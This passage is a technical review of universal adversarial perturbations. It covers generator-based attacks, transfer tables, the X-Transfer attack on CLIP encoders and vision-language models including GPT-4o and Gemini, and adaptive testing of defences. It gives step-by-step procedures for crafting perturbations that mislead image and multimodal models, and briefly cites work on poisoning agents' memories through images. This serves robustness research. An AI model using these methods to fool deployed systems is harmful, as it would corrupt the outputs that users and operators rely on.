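Because the generator's input noise never changes, GAP produces a single pattern, and the attacker can save it and delete the generator. The network only changes the search for that pattern. With a budget of 10/255, this pattern changed 80.1% of VGG-19's predictions, compared with 77.8% for the 2017 algorithm. With a Euclidean budget of 2,000, GAP did worse than that algorithm on ResNet-152, changing 79.5% of predictions compared with 88.5%.

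Hayes and Danezis draw a new list of 100 random numbers at each step, so their generator has to turn any such list into a working pattern. Their loss is

max(log p_c − log p_j, 0) + α‖v‖

where p_c is the perturbed image's probability for the class predicted on the clean image, and p_j is the largest of its other probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so the first term is the logit margin from the earlier list of losses, with its floor at zero. Once another class leads, only the second term still has a gradient, and it makes the pattern smaller. The scaling also starts at about a tenth of the budget and grows whenever the training loss stops falling.

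Hayes and Danezis tested whether a network that has to produce many patterns produces weaker ones by training generators on CIFAR-10 with fixed and with varying noise. The error rates were, respectively, 66.1% and 66.6% on VGG-19, 85.9% and 85.1% on ResNet-101, and 76.0% and 75.0% on DenseNet, so varying the noise made little difference to the strength of the attack. However, their loss did not encourage variety, and the patterns for different noise remained structurally similar.

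### NAG's two losses

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, add a reward for variety. Their generator takes ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Its last layer applies tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 10, so no pattern can exceed the budget. The first of its two losses is the fooling loss,

L_f = −log(1 − p_c)

with p_c as above. Its gradient with respect to the class's logit has size p_c, so, unlike uncapped cross-entropy, it is largest for images that the pattern has not yet fooled. L_f therefore needs no cap.

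On its own, L_f would let the generator ignore the noise and output the same strong pattern every time. The second loss, the diversity loss, penalises this:

L_d = −Σₙ d(f(xₙ + vₙ), f(xₙ + vₙ′))

In each batch, the generator makes one pattern vₙ for each image xₙ. The attack then shuffles the patterns so that each image also receives a second, different pattern, vₙ′. The loss uses the cosine distance d between the surrogate's class probabilities f for the two perturbed copies of the image. It falls when the two patterns push the image towards different wrong classes. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* trains its generator with a similar term.

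The total loss is L_f + λL_d, where a larger λ favours variety over strength. Mopuri and colleagues measured variety on ResNet-50 by counting how many labels make up 95% of the predictions on perturbed images. For a perfect classifier on the clean, balanced ImageNet validation set, the count would be 950.

| λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
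| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

They use λ = 1. On VGG-F, an older network, the count was 257 labels, compared with 173 for the 2017 algorithm. The 257 comes from averaging over ten patterns. This would raise the count even if each pattern had only a few dominant labels, so the figure describes the variety of the set, not of any one pattern. Hayes and Danezis also report that they tried and failed to replicate NAG's results without the original code.

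### What many patterns can show

Fooling rates vary from one pattern to another, and a trained generator can produce many patterns with little computation, so the variation is easy to measure. Over 100 patterns for VGG-F, NAG's white-box fooling rate averaged 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Ten of its VGG-F patterns tested on VGG-16 averaged 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so testing only one of them could easily have given 45% or 60%.

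Sampling also lets researchers study how working patterns relate to one another. Mopuri and colleagues chose two random inputs to a generator trained on ResNet-152 and took ten points on the line between them. The resulting patterns changed gradually from one to the next, and the fooling rate stayed high throughout. This suggests that at least some universal perturbations form connected regions, but the test doesn't cover patterns the generator never produces. Each input consists of ten numbers, so the outputs cover at most a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and there is no list of all working patterns to compare them with.

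Whether one method's patterns are more varied than another's depends on how variety is measured. Mopuri and colleagues write that repeated runs of the 2017 algorithm give very similar patterns, and they show GoogLeNet examples that look alike. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, however, found that their own GoogLeNet patterns were nearly perpendicular. These findings can both be right, because a striped pattern moved sideways by a quarter of the distance between stripes looks the same but is perpendicular to the original.

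A third use of a generator is to supply different patterns for retraining classifiers. For 20 rounds, Hayes and Danezis trained a generator against a CIFAR-10 classifier, then retrained the classifier on the generator's output. After each retraining, the classifier labelled nearly all the perturbed images correctly, but a newly trained generator could fool it again.

### Generators that take the image as input

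In a second version of GAP, the generator receives the photograph instead of noise and outputs a perturbation for that photograph. Most later generators work this way. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) uses a generator that outputs a whole altered image, then clips every pixel to within ε of the original. Training maximises a "relativistic" cross-entropy, which subtracts the clean image's logits from the perturbed image's before applying softmax. This loss measures how far the original class's logit has fallen relative to the others. The training images can be paintings, comics or chest X-rays.

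*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with the 2019 paper, adapts the idea to targeted attacks. Its method, TTP, trains the generator to make the distribution of the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images match that for real photographs of the target class, rather than to make the surrogate predict that class. It does the same for rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the source images. A third loss term matches how similar the images within each batch are to one another. TTP needs a separate generator for each target class, whereas GAP++, another generator-based method, needs only one because it takes the target label as an extra input.

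### Are these attacks universal?

Weng and colleagues count image-conditioned generators as universal because a trained generator works on any input image. This makes practical sense, since the attacker trains the generator once, needs no gradients afterwards, and can attack images that were not used in training. *Cross-Domain Transferability* likewise calls its generator an "instance-agnostic perturbation function", since it learns from a distribution of images rather than a single image.

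These attacks are not universal under the definition of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, because the perturbation is a function of the image x. Their definition fixes one vector v before drawing x at random. Weng and colleagues' definition also requires an image-agnostic perturbation, yet in their plots, their generators gave flat areas of a photograph a different texture from detailed ones. The researchers who built these generators also disagree on the label. Naseer and colleagues describe TTP's perturbations as specific to each input, and they review universal and generative attacks under separate headings.

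The stricter definition, which requires one fixed pattern for all images, is better for comparing attacks. If a reusable function were enough to make an attack universal, a program that runs the single-step gradient attack on a surrogate model would qualify too, since it accepts any image and never queries the victim model. The two kinds of attack also have different requirements, because an attacker can prepare a fixed pattern before the image exists but needs each image to use an image-conditioned generator.

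A generator that sees the image can change many more predictions than a fixed pattern can. In the linear example from the start, a fixed pattern could change at most half the predictions, but a generator that recognised the class could change nearly all of them by choosing between v and −v.

For real networks, the best evidence is in GAP, because Poursaeed and colleagues tested both versions with a budget of 10/255:

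| Test | One pattern for all images | New pattern for each image |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, fooling rate | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, fooling rate | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3, fooling rate | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception v3, targeted success, mean of 10 classes | 52.0% | 89.1% |

The image-conditioned generator's advantage is largest for the targeted attack, where a fixed pattern has to work on every kind of photograph. On VGG-16, though, the image-conditioned generator scores lower than the fixed pattern. It could ignore its input and output the best fixed pattern, so in a white-box test a lower score means that training fell short of what the network could have achieved.

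### What happens when one column holds both

*Cross-Domain Transferability* ranks its generator directly against attacks that don't look at the image. These are its fooling rates for attacks computed on VGG-16, with the same budget:

| Attack | Perturbation depends on the image | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | No | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Ask, Acquire and Attack | No | 71.6% | 45.3% |
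| 2017 algorithm | No | 78.3% | 63.4% |
| Generator trained on paintings | Yes | 99.6% | 47.9% |

No single pattern fooled VGG-16 on 99.6% of images, but a reader of the original table, which lacks the second column, would conclude that the best universal perturbation did. The table also doesn't show how much of the 21-point lead over the 2017 algorithm comes from seeing the image and how much from the new loss. The paper's supplement has a fairer comparison, with GAP's image-conditioned version, which changed 80.8% of VGG-16's predictions. The new generator therefore improves greatly on an attack of its own kind. Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for the effect of seeing the image, because in GAP's results that effect ranged from −3 to +16 points for untargeted attacks.

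The same problem affects the benchmark by Weng and colleagues. Its "noise-based" columns contain single patterns, while its "generator-based" columns use image-conditioned networks by default, so any gap between them reflects both how the perturbation is made and whether it depends on the image. Training a generator that takes only noise as input, with the same loss, would separate the two effects. A check that needs less computation is to add the perturbation generated for one photograph to all the others and measure the fooling rate again. If the rate hardly falls, the generator has in effect found a universal pattern.

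### When a generator is worth training

A trained generator runs quickly. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image on a Titan Xp graphics card for Inception v3, or 14 seconds for the 50,000 validation images. For street scenes of 1,024 × 512 pixels, where the attack targets the label of every pixel, the time rises to 133–336 milliseconds.

Papers tend to report training in epochs rather than hours, but epochs are enough to estimate roughly how many image gradients were computed through the surrogate. NAG's training levels off after 60 to 70 epochs on 10,000 images, and each image is used with two different patterns per epoch, for a total of 1.2 to 1.4 million gradients. Hayes and Danezis use 150 epochs on 40,000 ImageNet images, or 6 million gradients. The gradient ascent of Shafahi and colleagues took 50,000 for one pattern. A generator is therefore hard to justify for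 a single pattern, especially since later direct attacks have higher white-box fooling rates than NAG on the same networks. If separate runs of gradient ascent gave patterns varied enough for the purpose, NAG would start to save computation at about 25 patterns, and the network of Hayes and Danezis at about 120.

A generator may also need more training images. NAG's fooling rate on ResNet-152 rose from 61.5% with 1,000 training images to 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. Weng and colleagues found that the number of images hardly mattered, even with only 100, but their generator was image-conditioned and their surrogate was ResNet-50.

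An image-conditioned generator competes with image-specific attacks, which need no training. Training one for ten epochs on 80,000 paintings, as in *Cross-Domain Transferability*, takes as many gradient computations as running a ten-step attack on 80,000 images. For a single target class, TTP trains for 20 epochs on 50,000 images and an altered copy of each, which takes as many as a ten-step attack on 200,000 images. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) classes TTP as resource-intensive. Few tests involve that many images, so saving computation is rarely a good reason to train a generator. Training one makes more sense when the attack has to keep up with a live stream of images, or when the generator's perturbations transfer better than those of an attack that needs less computation.

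## Testing whether the perturbation carries over to other models and datasets

How well a perturbation transfers depends on both the surrogate model and the victim model, so papers report transfer in a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim.

### Building and reading a transfer table

To build such a table, a tester computes one pattern on each surrogate, adds it to the same test images for every victim and records the fooling rate in each cell. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this for DM-UAP, the attack that varies both the surrogate's weights and the training images, using 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255. Bold figures are white-box results.

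| Surrogate | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | **97.19** | 53.95 | 68.20 | 63.03 | 38.91 |
| GoogLeNet | 57.62 | **93.28** | 81.45 | 80.05 | 57.29 |
| VGG-16 | 49.35 | 57.18 | **98.43** | 94.12 | 49.97 |
| VGG-19 | 49.81 | 59.91 | 95.51 | **97.81** | 55.75 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.09 | 63.50 | 81.49 | 79.10 | **92.90** |

The paper summarises each row by its average. For VGG-16 the average is 69.81%, but this includes the pattern's 98.43% on VGG-16 itself, which isn't evidence of transfer. The other four cells average 62.7%. They include 94.12% on VGG-19, which mostly reflects how similar the two networks are, since VGG-19 is the same design with three more layers. On the other three networks, which have different designs, the pattern changes an average of 52.2% of predictions.

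Leaving out the same cells for other attacks can change their order. These are the averages for patterns computed on VGG-16:

| Attack | All five networks | Without VGG-16 | Without VGG-16 and VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-UAP | 69.8% | 62.7% | 52.2% |
| SGA | 67.1% | 59.4% | 48.4% |
| AT-UAP | 61.2% | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 60.9% | 52.9% | 42.9% |
| GAP | 57.2% | 50.4% | 41.6% |
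| 2017 algorithm | 48.1% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

AT-UAP is just ahead of plain gradient ascent in the published average, but 2.5 points behind it on the three unrelated networks, where even the GAP generator beats AT-UAP. DM-UAP leads SGA by 2.7 points in the published average and by 3.7 points on those three networks.

The transfer results also help show whether changing the surrogate's weights improves transfer, which DM-UAP's ablations left open. AT-UAP is the closest control because it also uses Adam and changes the training images, but keeps the weights fixed. DM-UAP has the higher fooling rate in all 20 transfer cells, by an average of 6.6 points overall and 10.7 points with 500 training images. The four transfer cells in each row test the same pattern, so this is closer to five independent comparisons than to 20. The table gives no spread between runs; for NAG's patterns on an unseen network,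 the standard deviation was 8.5 points.

Averages for different surrogates are harder to compare, because each surrogate has different victims. The two VGG networks are easy to fool: patterns from the three surrogates outside the VGG family change an average of 77.0% of VGG-16's predictions and 74.1% of VGG-19's, whereas patterns from other networks change only 50.5% of ResNet-152's. GoogLeNet's transfer average includes both VGG networks as unseen victims, which helps to raise it to 69.1%, 17 points above VGG-16's 52.2%. The gap is only 8 points on AlexNet and ResNet-152, the two victims outside the VGG family that both surrogates share.

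### Which surrogates transfer well

White-box fooling rates predict transfer poorly. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 have the lowest white-box rates in the table, but their perturbations transfer better than those of the other three surrogates to every unrelated victim they have in common. The same two surrogates also transfer best in the tests of SGA by Liu, Zhong and colleagues.

The most common explanation for good transfer is that the surrogate and victim models are similar. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), a paper on attacking the stored memories of AI agents through images, describes transfer as strongest between models that share an architecture family or a pre-training objective. The two VGG networks fit this description, but similarity of this kind doesn't explain why GoogLeNet is a better surrogate than VGG-19 for attacking ResNet-152.

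Transfer may also depend on which features the surrogate relies on. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) argues that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, pushes the network towards features that other architectures also use. A pattern that exploits those features should then transfer better. The paper's attack imitates an adversarially trained surrogate without retraining one, by changing each image slightly to counteract the patch and then improving the patch against the changed images. AT-UAP and DM-UAP use a similar two-stage search. However, the paper's argument is about patches that mislead robot-control models, so it only suggests what might happen with faint whole-image patterns.

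Zhang, Xu and colleagues also used vision transformers as surrogates. ViT and DeiT are two transformer families, and S, B and L stand for small, base and large. The table shows average fooling rates on the same five convolutional networks, so none of the averages includes a white-box result.

| Surrogate | Plain gradient ascent | SGA | AT-UAP | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.53 | 45.51 | 48.62 | 54.58 |
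| ViT-L | 30.05 | 39.23 | 45.07 | 49.95 |
| DeiT-S | 30.85 | 42.89 | 49.11 | 53.14 |
| DeiT-B | 32.82 | 35.89 | 36.62 | 39.50 |

The best result from a transformer surrogate is slightly below the 56.0% that AlexNet, the weakest convolutional surrogate, achieves on its four unseen victims. Larger transformers do worse than smaller ones of the same family, except under plain gradient ascent on DeiT. AT-UAP beats SGA on all four transformer surrogates, although SGA was usually ahead on convolutional ones. A ranking of attacks may therefore not hold for a different type of surrogate.

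The paper may have swapped the columns for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet in this test. DM-UAP's figures for VGG-16 are 10 to 18 points below those for VGG-19, though the two networks give similar results elsewhere. A swap wouldn't affect the averages.

### Using two surrogates together

Averaging the losses of several surrogates pushes the pattern to work on all of them, so it should rely less on the peculiarities of any one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this with AlexNet and VGG-16 as surrogates. Over six victims, DM-UAP averaged 76.9% and SGA 74.2%. More than half of that lead comes from AlexNet, which is one of the surrogates. On GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are neither surrogates nor from the same family as one, DM-UAP averaged 60.6% and SGA 58.0%.

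Combining VGG-16 and AlexNet as surrogates helped much more against GoogLeNet than against ResNet-152. DM-UAP's joint pattern changed 66.3% of GoogLeNet's predictions, compared with 57.2% for the VGG-16 pattern and 54.0% for the AlexNet pattern. On ResNet-152, the joint pattern changed 51.5% of predictions, barely more than the 50.0% for VGG-16 alone. A pattern computed only on GoogLeNet changed 57.3% of ResNet-152's predictions, so one well-chosen surrogate can beat two that transfer less well to the victim.

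### X-Transfer: choosing from up to 64 surrogates

X-Transfer, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, uses far more surrogates, all of them versions of CLIP. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a photograph, a user can write a caption for each class, such as "an image of a dog", and pick the class whose caption has the embedding closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no further training on those classes.

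The attack tries to move the image embedding away from where it started. Write fᵢ for the image encoder of surrogate i. The aim is to

minimise the average over i and x of cos(fᵢ(x + v), fᵢ(x)), subject to ‖v‖_∞ ≤ 12/255

The objective needs no labels or captions. Each cosine compares two embeddings from the same encoder, so the attack can combine encoders whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions. A targeted version instead maximises the similarity between the perturbed image and a text the attacker chooses.

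Huang and colleagues built pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. The smallest has four encoders from each of four architecture groups, and the larger pools add bigger encoders and more training datasets. Running every encoder at every step would be slow, so the attack selects only 4, 8 or 16 of them, depending on the pool. It ranks them by

scoreᵢ = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of encoder i's loss, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has selected it, and n is the total number of selections. A high loss means that the pattern has hardly moved the embedding, so the first term favours the encoders that are hardest to fool. The second term favours those that the attack has rarely tried. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them.

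Suppose the attack has made 400 selections. An encoder selected 100 times with an average loss of 0.6 scores 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95. Another, selected 25 times with a loss of 0.5, scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and ranks higher, although the pattern already fools it better. One step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 ImageNet images and add the current pattern to them.
2. Compute the score of every encoder in the pool and select the highest.
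3. Compute the loss for each selected encoder, then update its running average and count.
4. Average these losses, move every pixel value by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average, and clip the pattern to the budget.

The attack makes one pass through the images. With a pool of 16 encoders, selecting one per step took 0.3 days on a graphics processor, while using all 16 took 8.0 days. Huang and colleagues found that the perturbations from the two methods transferred about equally well.

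### How well X-Transfer's patterns transfer

Huang and colleagues attacked nine CLIP encoders from outside the pools. They tested zero-shot classification on eight datasets, which included ordinary photographs, food, cars and traffic signs. They measured success by the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the nine encoders. For each earlier attack, the table shows the version with the highest overall average.

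| Attack | Surrogates | Average of eight datasets | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 1 CLIP encoder | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| GD-UAP | 1 ImageNet classifier | 40.7% | 24.3% |
| TRM-UAP | 1 ImageNet classifier | 42.0% | 27.0% |
| ETU | 1 CLIP encoder | 49.8% | 34.1% |
| Meta-UAP | 3 ImageNet classifiers | 50.8% | 30.9% |
| C-PGC | 1 CLIP encoder | 51.6% | 40.4% |
| X-Transfer without a pool | 1 CLIP encoder | 48.4% | 31.2% |
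| X-Transfer | Pool of 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| X-Transfer | Pool of 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% |
| X-Transfer | Pool of 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% |

With a single encoder, X-Transfer's loss does no better than the best earlier attacks. Using the pool of 16 encoders adds 20.8 points. When Huang and colleagues selected encoders from this pool at random, the attack reached 66.9%, which accounts for 18.5 of those points. The bandit rule adds the other 2.3. These results suggest that the variety of encoders matters much more than the bandit rule's reward, which favours encoders that are hard to fool, although Huang and colleagues call that reward the primary driver of the attack's success.

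The scoring formula may explain why the rule makes so little difference. A pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 1,250 steps, and selecting four encoders per step gives about 5,000 selections. An encoder selected an average number of times would still have a bonus of about 0.23 at the end of the pass. If the encoders' losses differ by less than that, the rule will keep selecting all of them, much as random selection does.

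The gains shrink as the pool grows. Going from 16 to 32 encoders adds 4.4 points, and going from 32 to 64 adds 2.0. The larger pools also contain bigger encoders and use more of them at each step, so these gains don't come from pool size alone.

### What the comparison with earlier attacks shows

The earlier attacks used at most three surrogates. According to *LAMP*, C-PGC uses a generator to perturb both images and text, while ETU perturbs only images and optimises over parts of them. Huang and colleagues add patterns to images only, so their test leaves out C-PGC's text attack. The table is good evidence that X-Transfer's patterns transfer further than the published ones, but it can't show that X-Transfer's loss would beat C-PGC's if both attacks used the same encoders.

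Huang and colleagues partly filled this gap by using ETU's loss with the pool of 16 encoders. This got 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% of ETU's own single-encoder pattern, so more encoders don't help every loss. They attribute the difference to their simpler loss, which makes no assumptions about an encoder's design. They didn't test the pool with C-PGC or Meta-UAP.

Transfer also depends heavily on the choice of a single surrogate. C-PGC's best pattern from a ResNet-101 encoder averaged 24.3%, less than half of the 51.6% from a ViT-B/16. ETU shows a similar gap, with 25.2% for ResNet-50 and 49.8% for ViT-B/16. Seven of the nine victims are transformers, and Huang and colleagues found that ResNet surrogates transferred poorly to transformers, while transformer surrogates did transfer to ResNets. Different surrogates might do better if most of the victims were convolutional networks.

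X-Transfer's pools contain none of the victim models, but they do contain some related encoders. The smallest pool includes a smaller CLIPA encoder trained with the same method and dataset as the CLIPA victim. The largest adds a close relative of the EVA02-E/14 victim and several encoders trained on the same data as the MetaCLIP victim. These related encoders may raise the averages, as VGG-19 did for patterns from VGG-16. They can't explain the whole lead, because X-Transfer also did best on the five OpenAI victims, and no encoder in its pools was trained on OpenAI's data.

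Two earlier attacks, C-PGC and ETU, may also have had an advantage. Their best patterns came from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which is one of the nine victim encoders. Huang and colleagues leave that white-box result out of their plots for single encoders but describe the overall averages as covering nine encoders. If the averages include it, they overstate how well these two attacks transfer.

AdvCLIP's 3.1% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Its pattern also came from ViT-B/16. If the average includes that encoder and no victim model improved under attack, the drop on ViT-B/16 was at most 28%, which is low for a white-box test. AdvCLIP was meant for a different situation, in which the attacker has the original encoder and the victim is a fine-tuned version of it, so the 3.1% shows little about how well the attack works there.

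The budgets may differ too. Huang and colleagues chose 12/255 for X-Transfer because C-PGC and ETU use it, so these three attacks probably have the same budget. They give no budget for the GD-UAP, TRM-UAP, Meta-UAP or AdvCLIP patterns, which they downloaded from the original repositories or produced with the original code. The GD-UAP and TRM-UAP results described earlier used 10/255. If Huang and colleagues added patterns made at that budget without rescaling them, X-Transfer could change each pixel value by 20% more. That probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 30 points, but it could change the order of the earlier attacks, whose results are much closer together. Anyone with the files can check the budgets by finding the largest absolute value in each pattern.

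### Transfer to other datasets

A pattern made with one set of photographs may fail on another kind of image. X-Transfer computed its patterns on ImageNet photographs, but the pool of 16 still cut accuracy by 89.3% on traffic signs and 74.8% on food. Computing the pattern on MSCOCO instead, a set of captioned everyday scenes, lowered the average only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The choice of surrogate encoders therefore affects transfer more than the choice of images.

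The encoders even affect what the pattern looks like. Most X-Transfer patterns look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering. When Huang and colleagues used encoders fine-tuned on satellite and aerial images, the pattern looked like an aerial image, whether they computed it on such images or on ImageNet.

Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Meta-UAP is less than one point behind C-PGC overall, but 9.5 points behind on ImageNet. It makes up most of the difference on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it scores 79.3% and 93.4%. Chance also limits how high CIFAR-10 scores can go.

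Classifiers may be easier to fool on small images because these contain less detail. CIFAR-10 and STL10 have nearly the same ten classes, but CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL10 images are 96. The pattern from the pool of 16 cut accuracy by 86.6% on CIFAR-10 and by only 46.8% on STL10. This fits the earlier finding that universal patterns work least well on images with many edges and strong contrast.

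The same pattern can also make a model give most images a single label on one dataset but spread its errors over many labels on another. With the pattern added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images "ship" and 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray". On ImageNet, the most common label, "jay", covered only 18.0% of the images.

### Transfer to other tasks

CLIP encoders also match pictures with captions, so Huang and colleagues tested retrieval on MSCOCO. With the pool of 64, the share of images for which the encoder ranked a correct caption first fell by 71.8%, compared with 43.8% for C-PGC, the best earlier attack.

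Generating text is a more demanding test. Many vision-language models encode an image with CLIP and pass the result to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. The attack never optimises for this text. The table shows the relative drop in caption quality on MSCOCO and in accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. X-Transfer uses the pool of 64.

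| Model | Image encoder | Captions: best earlier attack | Captions: X-Transfer | Questions: best earlier attack | Questions: X-Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 22.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 17.2% | 29.6% | 28.8% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA ViT-G/14 | 12.1% | 28.6% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| BLIP2 | EVA ViT-G/14 | 13.0% | 64.1% | 42.8% | 67.3% |

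The damage depends on more than the image encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder, but the caption score falls by 53.3% for one and 29.6% for the other. The difference between BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 is larger still. Testing only the encoder would therefore poorly predict the damage to a complete model. X-Transfer leads overall, but several earlier patterns did more damage to MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz.

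For the targeted version, Huang and colleagues computed patterns for ten texts, such as "A great white shark flying over a bridge". They added each target text to the list of classes and counted a success when the encoder matched the image to it. With the pool of 64, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average over the eight datasets, and on 57.2% on ImageNet.

The vision-language models followed the target less exactly. Huang and colleagues compared the captions with the target text using BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words and gives 100 for identical texts. On MSCOCO, the average scores were between 11 and 18. In one example, LLaVA described a city skyline as "A shark is flying over a city", which matches the target's subject but uses different wording.

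### X-TransferBench

Huang and colleagues published their patterns, both targeted and untargeted, as a collection called X-TransferBench. It also contains every version of the earlier attacks that they tested and scripts for repeating the evaluations. A user can load a pattern and add it to a batch of images with a few lines of code.

Testing a new model against old patterns therefore takes little work. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model is vulnerable, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it is robust, because nobody computed the patterns for that model and an attacker could compute a new one on more similar surrogates. Researchers could also use the collection to settle the question about budgets by measuring the earlier patterns, scaling them to a common limit and running the comparison again. Scaling is only an approximation, since an attack that had the larger budget from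 the start might have found a different pattern.

### Evidence on newer multimodal models

The four vision-language models in X-Transfer's tests date from 2023. Later work targets commercial models whose weights are secret. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes one pattern for each target picture, with a budget of 16/255. The pattern is meant to make a model describe any photograph as if it showed the target. The attack uses several open image encoders as surrogates and brings the embeddings of perturbed photographs close to those of the target.

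A universal version of this attack is hard to optimise because each step depends on a random photograph, a random crop of it and a random crop of the target. Lu and colleagues average over several crops of the target to make the gradient less noisy. They also compute a shared starting pattern from many targets. With this pattern, 50 optimisation steps for a new target match or beat 300 steps without it.

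On photographs not used to compute the pattern, the paper reports a success rate higher than that of the strongest earlier universal attack, by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. It also names Claude 4.5 among the commercial models of interest, and all three models were released before 2026.

*DarkLLM* (2026) tests its universal perturbations on six frontier commercial models, which may include newer releases. They do better than AnyAttack, an earlier method, on most of these models, but attacks that optimise a separate perturbation for each image can achieve higher success rates.

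*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, with a universal patch covering 7 of the 577 squares into which the model divides an image. The patch made BLIP produce the chosen caption in 94–96% of cases. Parekh computed it on 20 images from Flickr and tested it on photographs from MSCOCO, so it transferred between datasets. But the attack was white-box, and the results are not evidence of transfer between models.

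*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers ten frontier multimodal models, but its attack is image-specific. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are the only commercial models of known version with reported results for universal perturbations. Whether one fixed pattern can fool the models released in 2026 remains largely untested.

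## Testing a defence

Testing a defence with a perturbation computed on the undefended classifier is a transfer test, because the defence changes the system being attacked. Perturbations are often much less effective on systems they were not computed on, so a low fooling rate may mean that the defence works, or only that the perturbation was made for a different system. Evaluators can distinguish these cases with an adaptive attack, which recomputes the perturbation against the defended classifier.

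### Recomputing the perturbation through the defence

Many defences process the image before the classifier receives it. Write D(x) for the processed image. An attacker who ignores the defence looks for a pattern that raises the loss on x + v. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the search:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(D(xᵢ + v)), subject to ‖v‖_∞ ≤ ε

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose its weights follow a normal distribution, and the defence removes each image's component along the attacker's pattern, ε · sign(w). A test with that pattern would show perfect protection, because the pattern no longer has any effect. But the defended system is still linear, with new weights, and a pattern aligned with those weights moves the score about 60% as far as the old pattern did before the defence.

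For a real network, the attacker can use gradient ascent on the average loss with a few changes:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of images, clip them to valid pixel values, and run them through the defence and the classifier.
2. Backpropagate the loss through both. If the defence contains a step without a useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, use the real step on the way forward and treat it as leaving the image unchanged on the way back.
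3. If the defence adds random noise, repeat with several draws of the noise and average the gradients.
4. Update the pattern and clip it to the budget.
5. Test the finished pattern on new images with fresh noise, then repeat the test with no pattern at all.

In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used substitutions like the one in step 2 to break several published defences against image-specific attacks. The test without a pattern in step 5 measures the minimum score, which even an attack with no effect would get.

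An adaptive attack can also fail because its search for a pattern went badly. The attacker could have reused the old pattern, so if the recomputed one does less damage, the search was weak and the result is not evidence of a strong defence.

### Cleaning the image with a second network

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed what they describe as the first defence dedicated to universal perturbations. It places another network, the rectifier, in front of the unchanged classifier. The rectifier outputs a corrected version of each image at the same size. To train it, they added universal perturbations to about half of 200,000 image crops and adjusted only the rectifier's weights, so that the classifier would give each rectified image the label it had given the clean original, even if that label was wrong.

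A separate detector breaks the difference between the rectifier's input and output into coarse and fine wave patterns, and uses these to classify the image as clean or perturbed. The classifier receives the rectified image if the detector finds a perturbation, and the original image otherwise.

The 2017 algorithm was too slow to supply hundreds of training patterns, so Akhtar and colleagues computed 20 for each network and type of budget, then made 230 more by taking random steps along the directions of the real ones. They kept five other real patterns for testing. No two real patterns of the same type had a normalised inner product above 0.15, so the test patterns were not near copies of the training ones, although they all came from the same algorithm.

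The paper's main measure is the defence rate, which divides the defended system's accuracy by the classifier's accuracy on clean images. The best result is 97.5%, for GoogLeNet, but only about half of the test images are perturbed, so even an undefended network scores well above zero. The paper's other figures imply that an undefended GoogLeNet keeps roughly 23% of its accuracy on the perturbed half, which would give a baseline defence rate of about 61%.

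The rise from 61% to 97.5% is still large. The undefended score matters more when a rectifier trained for one network is used on another. CaffeNet, with a rectifier trained for GoogLeNet and a maximum change of 10, has a defence rate of 73.8%. By the same estimate, it would score about 60% undefended, so the rectifier restores only about a third of the lost accuracy.

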